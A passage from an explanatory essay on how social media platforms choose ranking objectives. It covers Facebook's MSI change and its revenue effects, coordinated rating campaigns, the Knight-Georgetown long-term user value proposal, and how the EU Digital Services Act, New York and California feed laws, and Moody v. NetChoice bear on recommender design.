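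Fedorova and colleagues point out that such a protest can benefit the platform by making its recommendations more accurate and raising engagement. The rise in engagement is close to automatic, because their model counts the campaigners' extra ratings as engagement and leaves out the time they spend. In a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site for book lovers, a campaign also improved recommendations for readers of niche books with very little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, a share that few campaigns could hope to recruit.

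The campaigners' ratings no longer reflect what they enjoy, so a platform that treats ratings as evidence of value would misread them. The error helps people in this case, but a group that wanted to spread a rumour could use the same technique, and the platform would have trouble distinguishing the two groups using only their ratings.

### What a better measure costs the company

A company has a commercial reason to adopt a better measure if people who get more from each visit keep coming back. It has a reason to avoid one if the measure reduces viewing time, because

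advertising income = hours of use × adverts per hour × price per advert

A 5% fall in hours leaves income unchanged if the price per advert rises by about 5.3%. Advertisers may pay more to reach attentive users, and some refuse to appear beside certain posts. In Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, says advertisers dislike appearing next to incendiary material and cites a boycott by major advertisers over hate speech.

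By the end of 2017, before the MSI change, Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) said that changes of this kind had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, which is roughly two minutes per daily user, or 5% of the total according to WGBH (2018). Revenue for the quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier. At first sight, this suggests that a company can lose viewing time without losing revenue, but an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* said that revenue per advert had risen a lot.

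But Facebook also had 14% more daily users than a year earlier, and nobody outside the company can tell what it would have earned if it had kept the videos. In the United States and Canada, its daily users fell, which Reuters noted had never happened before. Zuckerberg predicted that the business would be stronger in the long term, which the quarter's revenue couldn't confirm.

MSI brought early gains that didn't last. According to an internal note from November 2019, described by Metz, it increased daily users, revenue and time in the News Feed during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the whole platform fell in tests in August 2018, but both findings could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. In India, however, MSI reduced daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing MSI with recommended videos in 11 countries. In early 2019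 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy. The company's interest in conversations between friends seems to have depended heavily on whether they helped it grow.

The better evidence for a short-term loss followed by a long-term gain is still the tests that Sigerson and colleagues describe, in which YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and Facebook sent fewer notifications. Even when the gain is real, a company has to wait for it. Suppose a change lowers viewing by 0.5% for three months and raises it by 0.2% after that. The company recovers its loss only after another seven and a half months. A company that relied on a two-week test would reject the change, and so would a manager who had to show results within six months.

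### What law and policy ask of a ranking

If a better measure permanently costs a company money, the company may adopt it only under outside pressure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms optimise for users' deliberate, forward-looking preferences, which is close to reflective endorsement. It ranks settings that users choose themselves as the best evidence of these preferences, where enough people use them. The accounts users follow and their survey answers can fill some of the gap, and a platform may predict the answers of people it didn't survey. A platform may also have a small group of users deliberate at length and apply their conclusions to everyone. The report does not accept behaviour that merely correlates with inferred preferences as sufficient evidence.

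By this standard, Facebook's Reels survey model would count as evidence of long-term value, but watch time alone would not. The list of followed accounts is less reliable than it seems, because the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed that a ranked feed changes whom people follow. The proposal also doesn't specify how much the better evidence should count, so a company could add predicted survey answers to its formula but give them almost no weight. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's suggestion that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control would partly solve this, because a company would find it harder to game a survey it doesn't run. But the survey wouldn't show whether the ranking or something else, such as autoplay, caused the regret.

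The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, mostly lets companies choose what their recommender systems optimize for. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems and why some matter more than others. The rule makes vague descriptions riskier, such as Facebook's 2017 statement to a reporter that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes" when they counted five times as much, but it doesn't forbid that weighting. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer an option that isn't based on profiling, which a reverse-chronological feed can satisfy. Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing user value, because they require the same platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' well-being, and to take the design of their recommender systems into account.

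In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed largely by whether it uses information about the user or their device to select posts. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would therefore generally be restricted in the same way as one ranked by predicted clicks, even if teenagers regretted using it much less. The industry group NetChoice sued over California's law that November, so what platforms must do may also depend on the courts.

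The ranking objective may also affect how far the US Constitution protects a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts by its own content standards as protected expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. A company that demotes hostile posts on principle may have a stronger free-speech claim than one that shows people whatever they click on. It is unclear how courts would treat a feed ranked by predicted survey answers, because the answers reflect users' judgements but the company chooses the question.
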